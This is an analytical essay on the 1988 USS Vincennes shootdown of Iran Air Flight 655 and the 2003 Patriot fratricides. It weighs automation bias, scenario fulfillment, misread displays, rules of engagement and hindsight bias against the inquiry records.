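# Competing explanations of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, and the problem of hindsight

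## The rival explanations and how to test them

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the southern Persian Gulf. The Airbus A300 was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had reported the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. Two SM-2 missiles hit the airliner about eight nautical miles from the ship. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) consists of the findings of the formal inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed them.

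At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery fired on a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A descending towards its base in Kuwait. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's emissions, according to the British inquiry summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

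On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet on a bombing run near Karbala, south of Baghdad, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as CBS News reported. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted eleven engagements by US Patriot units in that war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, and the Army asked his group to study the two losses, which the military calls fratricides.

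### Aegis, Patriot and IFF

The Vincennes carried Aegis, the combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles on US cruisers and destroyers. The computer keeps a running record, called a track, of every object the radar detects, with a number, position, speed, altitude and assigned identity. Flight 655 was track 4131. The crew handled tracks in the combat information center (CIC), the room where a warship's sensor data come together and officers direct its weapons. Operators there could read a track's altitude on small text displays, but the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his review of the inquiry that Aegis could not recognize types of aircraft; people in the CIC put the label "F-14" on track 4131.

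Patriot is the Army's ground-based air and missile defense system, and its computer does assign such labels. It sorts tracks by flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answers an identification query. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that an operator must authorize a shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In 2003 the batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that they had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

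Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a coded reply in one of several modes. Modes 1 and 2 are military. Civilian air traffic control uses Mode 3, which military aircraft can also send. Mode 4 is an encrypted military reply. A valid Mode 4 reply marks a friend, but other results are less conclusive. Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civilian codes and flew along civilian air routes, so a Mode 3 reply did not prove that an aircraft over the Gulf in 1988 was civilian. No reply can mean an enemy aircraft, a missile, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

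### Five explanations

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. In *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka, who studied automated cockpits for NASA, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. Errors of commission occur when people follow a machine's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission occur when they miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested cadets at the US Military Academy for over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations.

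Skitka measured both in a laboratory. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, although Skitka had told them that their gauges were always right and that the aid was not. They estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82 percent, but it was actually 94 percent. They still scored better over the whole session than the unaided students, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

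The study's design is more useful here than its numbers, which came from students at a low-stakes task and do not carry over to a missile crew. Skitka had a comparison group without the machine and a second instrument that was certain to be right. Investigators of a shootdown have neither. Without them, a diagnosis of automation bias can become circular, because any reliance on a machine looks excessive once it has ended badly. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) defines automation bias as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation". To show that reliance was unwarranted, investigators need evidence that another source contradicted the machine and that the operator had the time and the means to consult it.

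Combat stress is a different kind of explanation, because the machine may have given correct data that the crew misread. Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist when the ship's data tapes did not match what his witnesses remembered seeing. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that one operator had probably engaged in "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he unconsciously fitted incoming data to a situation he already expected. This explanation combines stress and expectation, but either can occur without the other. A firm expectation can lead even a calm person to misread a number. Stress alone should produce errors in both directions, some making the aircraft look more dangerous and some less, so errors that all lean toward the expected threat are evidence of expectation. Stress needs separate evidence, such as the noise and workload in the room or the same people's performance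 in drills. A badly designed display can also cause misreadings when there is little stress or expectation.

Command culture is the habits and expectations that a commander or a service sets about when to seek, avoid or escalate a fight. The incident is poor evidence for it, because almost any decision to fire looks aggressive if the target was innocent. The same commander's conduct in earlier encounters is better evidence, as is the conduct of other units with similar equipment and orders. Culture can also shape how people treat machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organization. If trainers taught Patriot crews to trust the system, as later studies of those crews reported,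 then culture would explain the source of the automation bias and would not be a rival explanation.

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders stating when a unit may use force, including against an aircraft that has not yet attacked. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS Stark in 1987, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules making clear that they could respond before being shot at. Such rules can explain why a commander who believed an aircraft was hostile was allowed to fire, but not why the commander believed it.

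Investigators can also read obedience to the rules in two ways. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but listed the rules among the contributory factors because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Both can be right, because if the rules were at fault, we would expect a crew that obeyed them to kill its allies. It remains to be shown that a different rule would have stopped the shot and still let the battery defend itself against a real missile.

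Situational ambiguity means that the evidence available at the time did not settle what the aircraft was, even for a careful observer. One test is how another observer judged the same aircraft. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, judged it to be no threat. This counts against ambiguity as the only explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not in the gun battle. It also matters whose evidence was ambiguous, because a track can be clear on a console and still be reported wrongly to the captain. Fogarty thought the captain of the Vincennes might have held his fire had he relied only on his own combat system's data, but the captain was working mostly from what his officers told him.

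| Explanation | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, commission | The machine's output was wrong, people acted on it, and a source that contradicted it was within reach | The output was right, or the crew had no time or means to check it |
| Automation bias, omission | The machine flagged nothing, and people missed a sign that they catch when they work without it | People saw the sign and weighed it, or unaided crews miss it just as often |
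| Combat stress with scenario fulfillment | The output was right, people under strain misread it, and their errors leaned toward the threat they expected | Calm crews misread it too, the display invites the mistake, or the errors go both ways |
| Command culture | The same habit shows in earlier incidents, and units with other habits held back in similar conditions | Units with other habits did the same, or the commander had passed up chances to fire |
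| Rules of engagement | The rules allowed the shot given what the crew believed, and a workable stricter rule would have stopped it | The crew broke or misread the rules, or any workable rule would have allowed the shot |
| Situational ambiguity | A calm, competent observer with the same data would also have been unsure | Such an observer would have identified the aircraft |

The surviving records support some of these tests better than others. For the Vincennes, engineers recovered tapes that show second by second what data the computer held on track 4131, so anyone can compare the machine's output with what people said. But the engineers could not extract the display data for the captain and two of his senior officers, so the tapes don't show what those three had called up on their screens. The public record on the Patriot shootdowns is thinner. The Defense Science Board task force found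 that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes, and its full report is classified.

### How the explanations combine

Much of the disagreement over these cases comes from people answering different questions: why a false belief about the aircraft arose, why nobody corrected it, or why it led to firing. Rules of engagement bear almost entirely on the third question, and ambiguity bears on the first two. Automation bias can also bear on the first two, since a crew that accepts a wrong label usually hasn't looked for evidence against it. Scenario fulfillment best explains why a belief survives contrary data, but the original expectation has to come from something else, such as an intelligence warning or an earlier misidentification. Culture may affect all three. An explanation that blames the rules may therefore be compatible with one that blames stress.

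The rival explanations conflict when they concern the same piece of information. The machine's altitude reading was either right or wrong, and if it was right, it cannot have misled the crew in the way that automation bias requires. But a crew uses many cues, and each needs its own test. The Vincennes crew made mistakes about both an IFF code and an altitude, and the two mistakes may have different causes.

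Claims that one factor was enough deserve some suspicion for the same reason. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation, and the speed of automated action, was probably enough on its own to cause the loss of the Tornado, though it grants that other systems might have prevented it. The British board held that a Mode 4 reply from the aircraft would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. If so, automation was sufficient only once the transponder had failed to answer. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, made a safer claim when he told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, but it doesn't help rank the causes.

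Other possible explanations concern earlier decisions. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents, including the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses, to flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software. One of its examples is an earlier Patriot failure, in which running the computer continuously for a long time degraded its tracking. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the machine for so long without a restart. This kind of explanation supplements the five by explaining why the operators had that machine and that display in front of them. Testing it means finding out whether the developers knew, or could easily have learned, how crews would use the system.

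### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Everyone who applies these tests already knows what the aircraft was. Hindsight bias is judging an outcome to have been more foreseeable than it was because one knows it happened. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result rather than by the information available when it was made. Suppose a crew has good evidence that an approaching aircraft is 90% likely to be hostile. It fires, and the aircraft turns out to be friendly. Faulting the decision for that result alone would be outcome bias.

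- Hindsight bias: "They should have seen that it was probably friendly."
- Outcome bias: "Nine in ten was the right estimate, but firing was a bad decision", from a judge who would have praised the same shot had the aircraft been hostile.

The first judge has the probabilities wrong. The second has them right and still lets the result decide.

Hindsight bias most distorts the test for ambiguity and findings of omission. The test for ambiguity requires investigators to imagine an observer who does not know the answer, and a finding of omission requires them to say which signs a crew should have noticed. Outcome bias is more of a danger in judging command culture, because the same quick shot can seem decisive or aggressive depending on what it hit.

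An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the Patriot units that shot down the F/A-18, finding that he had enough evidence after launch to terminate the engagement. Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias". He may be right, but the board's knowledge of the outcome does not by itself make its finding false. Whether the finding is correct depends on what the officer's displays showed in the seconds after launch, and on whether another trained officer, shown the same displays and not told the outcome, would have stopped the missile.

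## USS Vincennes, 1988: why the crew reported a diving fighter

Two days after the shootdown, a courier took the Vincennes's data tapes to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia. The head of the center's Aegis office told the inquiry that the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with. Flight 655 climbed steadily from take-off until the missile hit it, and its speed levelled off at about 380 knots. It answered IFF queries only in Mode 3, with the code 6760 that the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned. The ship's radar and the aircraft's transponder both showed the climb, and witnesses on the frigate Sides also reported it. People in the Vincennes's CIC, however, said that the aircraft was an F-14, that it was sending the military code Mode 2 1100, and that it was diving toward the ship.

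### The seven minutes

The Vincennes's radar detected the airliner at 10:17 Iranian time. The ship had been firing at Iranian gunboats since 10:13. The US Department of Defense's timeline of what followed combines the tapes with testimony and log entries, and its times for spoken statements are partly estimates.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | In the CIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
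| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | – | Operators class the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First warning on the military distress frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | The identification supervisor reports Mode 2 1100 and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
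| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | First reports of a descent, as some witnesses remember it |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | The air-warfare officer hears repeated reports of a descent |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | The first missile leaves the launcher |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | The first missile hits |

The crew suspected the aircraft from the start. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, and the Navy had warned the ship that Iranian F-14s had recently moved there. The aircraft took off 27 minutes after Flight 655's scheduled departure at 09:50, and the airport's next airline departure was at 12:40. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, says the identification supervisor ruled out Flight 655 because of the delay.

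By 10:20 the room was hard to work in. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed with a round in the barrel, so the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. The officers and operators shared an internal voice circuit, net 15. So many stations had joined it that it degraded, and people had to shift between it and net 16.

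At about 10:21, one officer saw that the aircraft was climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air traffic, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. According to Admiral Crowe's review, nobody else in the CIC questioned the F-14 identification.

### The Mode 2 reading

The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 mainly because the identification supervisor announced a reading of Mode 2 code 1100, which the ship's intelligence already linked to Iranian F-14s. An assistant then labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens. But Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode 2 equipment, and the computer's file on track 4131 never contained a Mode 2 reply.

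The supervisor probably did see the code, but from a different aircraft. He was using a remote control indicator, which was separate from the text display that showed the computer's file on a track. When he selected ("hooked") a track, the indicator picked up IFF replies from a limited area around the track's position at that moment. This area, the range gate, did not follow the aircraft, and the operator had to move it by hand. The tapes show that he hooked Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. At its recorded speeds, the airliner flew six or seven nautical miles in that time, while the gate stayed over an airfield used by military aircraft. A reply from any of them would have looked to him like one from Flight 655.

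A signal from an aircraft on the ground would not normally reach a ship more than 40 miles away. But that morning there was a strong duct, a layer of air that traps radio waves close to the surface and carries them farther than usual. The duct reached about 485 feet, and the engineers at Dahlgren confirmed from the tapes that it was extending the range of the ship's radar.

Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had matched a stray reply to the wrong aircraft. This is a reconstruction, because nobody identified the aircraft that sent the reply, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, called it only plausible. Still, it accounts for the code, its brief appearance and its absence from the computer's file. Fogarty also noted that an Iranian aircraft that took off as the ship fired its missiles was sending Mode 1 code 11, which an operator could confuse with 1100. That signal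 appeared about four minutes after the F-14 report, so it could only have affected what people remembered later.

The crew had a chance to catch the mistake. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the officers over net 15, queried the aircraft again after the Mode 2 report and got only a Mode 3 reply. This removed the one positive reason for the identification, though it did not prove the identification wrong. Crist found that the coordinator and the captain's air-warfare officer were still convinced of it.

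Two other men remembered seeing Mode 2 1100 themselves, one of them on a text display that should have shown the computer's data. The identification supervisor and an air controller also misremembered the civilian code, as 6675 instead of 6760. That mistake makes the aircraft look neither more nor less dangerous, and Fogarty attributed it to imperfect recall.

### What the witnesses remembered of the descent

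The ship apparently did not record what people said to one another about altitude. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, writes that the ship recorded its radio circuits but not its internal voice communications. Dotterway, citing Rogers, says that nets 15 and 16 were not recorded. Nancy Roberts supervised Dotterway's thesis, so the two accounts are not independent. Fogarty's timeline is consistent with them, though, since it relies on later recollections for remarks made inside the CIC.

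The radio warnings are a partial substitute. Operators broadcast them on the civilian and military distress frequencies, and most included the aircraft's altitude. The warnings gave 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21, then 9,000 and 10,000 at 10:22, all of which match the computer's figures. So at least one person in the CIC was reading the altitude correctly and saying it aloud when the airliner was 20 miles away. A warning in the last minute gave no altitude but correctly gave the speed as 385 knots.

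The memories look quite different.

| Witness | Remembered | On the tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Air-warfare officer | 9,800 feet at 38 to 40 miles | About 4,000 feet |
| Radar tracker | 12,000 feet at 25 miles | 8,400 feet |
| Tactical information coordinator | 11,000 feet at 15 miles | 11,000 feet |
| Air controller | 7,700 feet at 15 miles | 11,000 feet |
| Operator on the civilian frequency | 7,800 feet and 450 knots at about 15 miles | 11,000 feet and about 370 knots |
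| Identification supervisor | 7,800 feet and 445 knots during the engagement | Above 12,000 feet and about 380 knots |
| Tactical information coordinator | 10,000 feet at 10 miles | 12,950 feet |
| Radar tracker | 7,800 feet at 10 miles | 12,950 feet |
| Missile system supervisor | 7,000 feet at 6 miles | The missile had already hit, at 8 miles |

In the crew's accounts, the early altitudes tend to be too high and the late ones too low. People who came to believe that the aircraft had dived may have adjusted the earlier altitudes to fit. The radar tracker, for example, later remembered 12,000 feet at about 10:22. The warning broadcast on the military frequency at 10:22 gave 9,000 feet, and he seems to have been the man who read those warnings out.

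Witnesses recalled the aircraft being at 7,800 feet at different ranges, from 15 miles down to six, but a diving aircraft passes through that altitude only once. According to the tapes, Flight 655 was at 7,800 feet twice, first while climbing, between 29 and 25 miles from the ship, and again while falling toward the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Fogarty matched the air control supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet at six miles to the falling aircraft. The missile struck at eight miles, so the witnesses who remembered a range of six miles were recalling something they saw after the hit.

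The crew had plenty of opportunity to pass the 7,800-foot figure around. One man recalled noting it on his console at the time of the hit, and another heard someone say it after the shot. That evening the ship sent a report describing an F-14 that had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Fogarty's team began its interviews three days later, and the formal hearing opened a week after that. The radar tracker said of the figure, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." He probably did see it, but nearly a minute later than he thought.

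Someone probably did report a descent before the captain fired. The coordinator testified that he made such reports, the air-warfare officer and the captain that they received them, and several others that they heard them. But the witnesses disagree about when the reports began. The radar tracker put the start of the descent between 25 and 20 miles, while the coordinator remembered reporting it at 11 miles or less. Crowe allowed only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Crist described the air-warfare officer passing on false information, including the descent, during the last minute and 40 seconds. The operator on the civilian frequency, who remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, did not recall hearing reports of a descent on his circuit. The testimony is therefore good evidence that someone reported a descent shortly before the missiles were launched,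 but it does not reliably establish what altitude any particular person saw on a display.

### Scenario fulfillment and the medical finding

Fogarty attributed those reports mainly to scenario fulfillment by the tactical information coordinator, who had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14. The coordinator also thought that the officer coordinating the ship's air defense was weak and inexperienced, and he had begun to act as a leader himself. He testified that he used every opening on net 15 to remind the senior officers of the aircraft during the gun battle, and others reported that he was yelling by the end. His own text display would have shown a rising altitude.

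Expectation fits the pattern of errors better than stress alone does. Apart from the neutral mistake about the civilian code, the crew's mistaken reports made the aircraft look more like the attacker they expected. They had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and an Iranian patrol plane to the west was positioned to guide a fighter to the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* describes how the crew came to see the aircraft as the spearhead of a "coordinated attack" with the gunboats.

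But the medical support for the finding is thin. The psychiatrist and the physiologist reached Bahrain after the hearing had closed on 19 July, and Fogarty signed his report on 28 July, so they had nine days at most. They could establish that people under threat sometimes distort what they see and that the conditions for it were present on the Vincennes, but not that it had happened. They had not observed the crew in action and had no recording of what people said. By then the witnesses had testified and knew that they had shot down an airliner, so no interview could reliably separate a misperception at 10:23 from a false memory that formed later. Fogarty was suitably cautious, writing that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". One of the medical officers, whom Crist quotes, said only that the concept of scenario fulfillment could seem to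 apply.

Rogers's 1992 book, as quoted by Roberts, gives a different medical opinion. Rogers had asked a Navy medical team how five people at five separate consoles could have seen something that the tapes did not support. The team replied that it was "highly implausible" for five or more people to share the same distortion. Roberts treats these doctors as the ones who advised Fogarty, but says they left on 7 August after three days with the crew. Fogarty's report of 28 July already contains medical advice, so there may have been two visits or two teams.

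The objection would be strong if five people had independently misread five displays. Crowe doubted that they had, noting that three others in the CIC supported the coordinator's belief in a descent but that it was unclear whether they had reached it on their own. A single misreading could have led to five similar accounts if one person insisted on it over a shared circuit and several people saw or heard the same number after the hit.

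Roberts is more convincing on how stress came to be treated as an established cause rather than a possible one. On 3 August, while Crist was still reviewing the inquiry, the Los Angeles Times' *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing* reported the stress explanation, citing unnamed defense officials, one of whom said there had been no problems with Aegis. In October five psychologists testified to Congress that failures of judgment under stress had clearly contributed to the shootdown. They had worked from Fogarty's report and the reviews of it, which described stress as only a possible cause. Congress then funded a research program on decision-making under stress, and studies from that program cited the Vincennes as an example.

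### Range read as altitude

Fogarty also suggested a simpler mistake. After the aircraft came within 15 miles, the coordinator may have called out only its range and others may have mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his own display. The range was falling as the altitude rose, and near the end both figures were between about 9 and 13, with range in miles and altitude in thousands of feet.

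Two details in the US Department of Defense's report fit the idea that the coordinator misread range as altitude, although neither Fogarty nor his reviewers make the connection. Crist describes the coordinator as reporting a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate he would get by reading each mile of range as 1,000 feet of altitude. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. These details aren't proof, because such round figures might also come from a man reconstructing events from memory. But someone in a normal state of mind could make this mistake while hurrying to read a crowded display. Expectation could then explain why nobody questioned the result.

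Confusing range with altitude cannot explain everything the crew reported. It would not produce a false speed, and it does not explain a descent that began at 20 or 25 miles, if anyone really reported one that early.

### The reused track number

Rogers has long rejected the idea that his crew imagined the descent. The explanation he gave Dotterway starts from Link 11, the data link over which US and allied ships share their radar tracks. Each ship numbers new tracks from a block reserved for it. In his account, the error developed as follows:

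1. The Vincennes and the Sides detected Flight 655 at almost the same moment. The Vincennes numbered it 4474. The Sides took a number from the wrong block, dropped off the link, rejoined it and reported the aircraft again as 4131.
2. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks, kept 4131 for the airliner and released 4474 for reuse. It gave the operators no alert.
3. The destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, gave the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending and gaining speed.
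4. HMS Manchester, a British warship, joined the link and brought the A-6's track into the Vincennes's picture at about 10:22.
5. Rogers, who still knew the airliner by its old number, asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and someone reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The tapes confirm part of this. Another aircraft did carry the airliner's old track number, 4474, and at 10:22, about two minutes before the ship fired its missiles, someone at FC-1, a fire-control console on the Vincennes, called up its data for five seconds. Forty seconds later the track dropped out of the system. The aircraft was 110 miles away to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, close to the 445 and 450 knots that two witnesses remembered.

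Fogarty ruled out a data-link mix-up on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 during the engagement. This does not address Rogers's explanation, which depends on 4474, a number that two aircraft carried one after the other. Roberts reports Rogers's claim that the investigators were briefed on the number change, but Roberts could find no sign that they had used the information.

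Dotterway made a much broader claim, that eight crew members had been looking at the A-6's data. She took 18 altitudes that crew members remembered and removed those that roughly matched the tapes, along with two that seemed out of place, which left nine. The correlation between altitude and time was −0.49 among all 18, a weak downward trend, and −0.84 among the nine. Adding the reading from FC-1 to the nine brought it to −0.90. She took this as evidence of a second aircraft. But removing the memories that fit a climb would leave memories of a descent, whatever had caused them.

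The timing is also a problem, because six of the nine memories are of 10:24, when track 4474 had already dropped out of the system. The text displays also showed range and bearing beside altitude. Anyone looking at the A-6 would have seen a range of about 110 miles, but these witnesses remembered ranges of 25 miles or less.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* nevertheless presents the track-number error as fact, saying that the report of a descent was true but for the wrong aircraft. The evidence is too weak to establish this. The captain's question and the answer to it are known only from recollection. Fogarty's report includes no recollection from whoever was working at FC-1. The published reading from that console gives only one altitude, so it cannot show whether the A-6 was climbing or descending.

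A more modest version is easier to believe. Someone may have given one wrong answer about 4474 when the airliner was about 20 miles away, and a crew that already expected an attack may have taken it to mean the aircraft was diving. The number error would then have given the crew the false information, and scenario fulfillment would have kept them believing it. Nothing in the record rules this out, but Rogers's account is the only direct evidence that anyone said the wrong answer aloud.

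### The displays

A false report of a descent would have been much easier for the officers to catch if the four large screens, each 42 inches square, had shown altitude. The screens showed a track as a symbol, with a line for its course and speed and a label that an operator could type. On the text displays, an officer had to pick the altitude out of a block of figures that included range, bearing, course, speed and IFF codes, and he had to remember the previous reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

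Poor design contributed to other misunderstandings. The supervisor's screen showed the symbol for Flight 655 moving toward the ship, but the gate on his IFF indicator stayed where it was. The large screen in front of the air-warfare officer showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line, so an aircraft three or four miles from the center looked off course.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected track. Crowe saw a partial reconstruction of the shootdown at a mock-up of the Aegis displays and asked for further work on their design, including an indicator of whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Both also said Aegis had performed as designed. These findings are compatible because a system can measure altitude accurately and still display it in a way that people under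 pressure are likely to miss.

The displays better explain why the first false report went uncorrected than why someone made it. The coordinator and the air-warfare officer each had the right altitude on a text display at their own positions, and Crist thought a quick look would have settled the question. The air-warfare officer also had to relay reports by radio on both the gun battle and the aircraft, which Fogarty believed made it harder for him to check the track himself. A proper test would count how many other crews made the same mistakes with the same displays but no gun battle, and Fogarty's report describes no such test.

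### Did the crew trust the machine too much?

The best evidence for automation bias is the Mode 2 reading. The supervisor took a code from an electronic indicator and applied it to the airliner, and the F-14 identification lasted until the missiles hit, even though the computer's file and the coordinator's second query showed only Mode 3. The label on the large screens may have made this worse, because from across a room a label typed by a colleague looks much like one generated by the computer. Crist wrote that the supervisor's report and the entry of "F-14" into the system formed "a positive, authoritative identification".

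But a person connected the code to the airliner, and another person typed the label. The more automated part of the system, which matched IFF replies to tracks by itself, was correct throughout. No published testimony shows that any officer believed the computer had identified an F-14. The error is more accurately described as over-reliance on one instrument than as a general deference to automation.

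Automation bias does not explain the crew's error about altitude. The computer had the altitude right and the crew acted against it, which is why Fogarty thought that a captain relying on the system's data alone might not have fired. The air-warfare officer testified that he had come to realize that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the operators before and considered them reliable, so when they reported a descent at close range, he passed the report on without checking it.

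Rogers may have made one error of omission. If he did ask about track 4474, he was relying on the computer to keep the same number on the same aircraft, and he missed a change that triggered no alert. Skitka's students made the same kind of mistake, but she could compare them with an unaided group. For the Vincennes, the only evidence is the captain's memory of his question, although the lack of an alert was a design flaw whether or not he asked it.

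## USS Vincennes, 1988: why the captain fired

Captain Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. His air-warfare officer had told him that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, and then that it had turned into an attack position and was diving toward the ship. The aircraft was not an F-14, and it had not turned to attack or dived, but Rogers did not know that. Whether the reports justified firing also depends on his other reasons, his orders and how his ship usually operated.

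### Sixteen indicators

Rogers gave the Navy's inquiry 16 reasons for declaring track 4131 hostile. When the U.S. Department of Defense published the inquiry's report in 1988, it redacted the reason about the range at which the ship's own missiles became less likely to hit. It later released a fuller text with all 16. The table groups them by subject.

| Rogers's indicator | Accuracy | Value as evidence of an attack |
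|---|---|---|
| F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas | True | Made meeting one more likely |
| Iranian fighters flew during the naval battle of 18 April | True, though they were F-4s | A reason to connect the aircraft with the gunboats |
| Intelligence warned of an attack around 4 July | True | General warning |
| Iran would probably retaliate within 48 hours for an Iraqi victory | True, but the message to ships predicted attacks by the Revolutionary Guard, which mainly used boats | Weak |
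| F-14s could carry weapons for attacking ships | Uncertain; the inquiry found no record of F-14s dropping bombs | Relevant only if it was an F-14 |
| It did not answer radio warnings | True | Weak |
| It was off the centerline of the air corridor | True, by about three miles, but well inside the corridor | Weak |
| It was lower than airliners usually flew | True, because it had just taken off | None |
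| It was gaining speed | True until the last minute | None; a climbing Airbus and a patrolling F-14 fly at similar speeds |
| It was closing on a constant bearing | Nearly true | Weak |
| It gave off no radar signals | True | None |
| It sent Mode 2 code 1100 | False | Strong, if true |
| It was descending | False | Strong, if true |
| It was maneuvering into an attack position | False | Strong, if true |
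| The ship's missiles were less effective inside ten miles | True | None, but it set a deadline |
| Nobody could identify it by sight | True | None |

Only the three false items would clearly distinguish an attacking fighter from an airliner on its way to Dubai. Five of the others describe the general danger, and two describe the ship's limits. The remaining six describe things a harmless flight from Bandar Abbas would also have done.

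An aircraft on a collision course keeps a constant bearing as its range decreases. The recorded bearing from the Vincennes to the airliner changed from 025 degrees at long range to 018 at 16 miles and 010 at ten. On its recorded course of about 210 degrees, the airliner would have passed three or four miles west of the ship. An attacker could still have been a threat at that distance, since an aircraft can launch a Maverick missile from up to 13 miles. But the Vincennes was only a mile from the centerline of the Dubai air route, so any airliner on that route would have come toward it.

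Rogers's use of the missing radar signals is harder to follow. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he held his fire partly because his operators had detected no fighter radar. He later included the same lack of signals in his list, adding that an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The Airbus carried a weather radar, but the ship was unlikely to detect it because its beam was narrow and the climbing aircraft was pointing upward. The lack of signals therefore fit both an F-14 and an airliner.

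The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe thought neither of the main errors, the Mode 2 reading and the reported descent, was critical. He argued that without the Mode 2 reading the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away was still low enough to attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe added that the report of a descent came after Rogers already had permission to fire.

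That last point is weak, because Rogers had received permission when the aircraft was about 28 miles away and had then let it come within 20 miles without firing. He may instead have fired because of the report of a descent, which reached him 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, or because the aircraft was approaching his limit of ten miles. These happened at about the same time, and the evidence cannot separate their effects.

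Crowe argued more broadly that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came". This puts the burden of proof on the aircraft. An airliner could have met it only by answering the radio or turning away. Whether Rogers was right to demand so much depends largely on his orders.

### The rules after the Stark

The rules of engagement, revised after the attack on the USS Stark in May 1987, allowed commanders to act on hostile intent, meaning signs that an attack was coming. They also stressed that commanders had a duty to protect their ships and crews, so a commander could also fail by holding fire. In September 1987 the United States warned aircraft in the region to listen to the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves.

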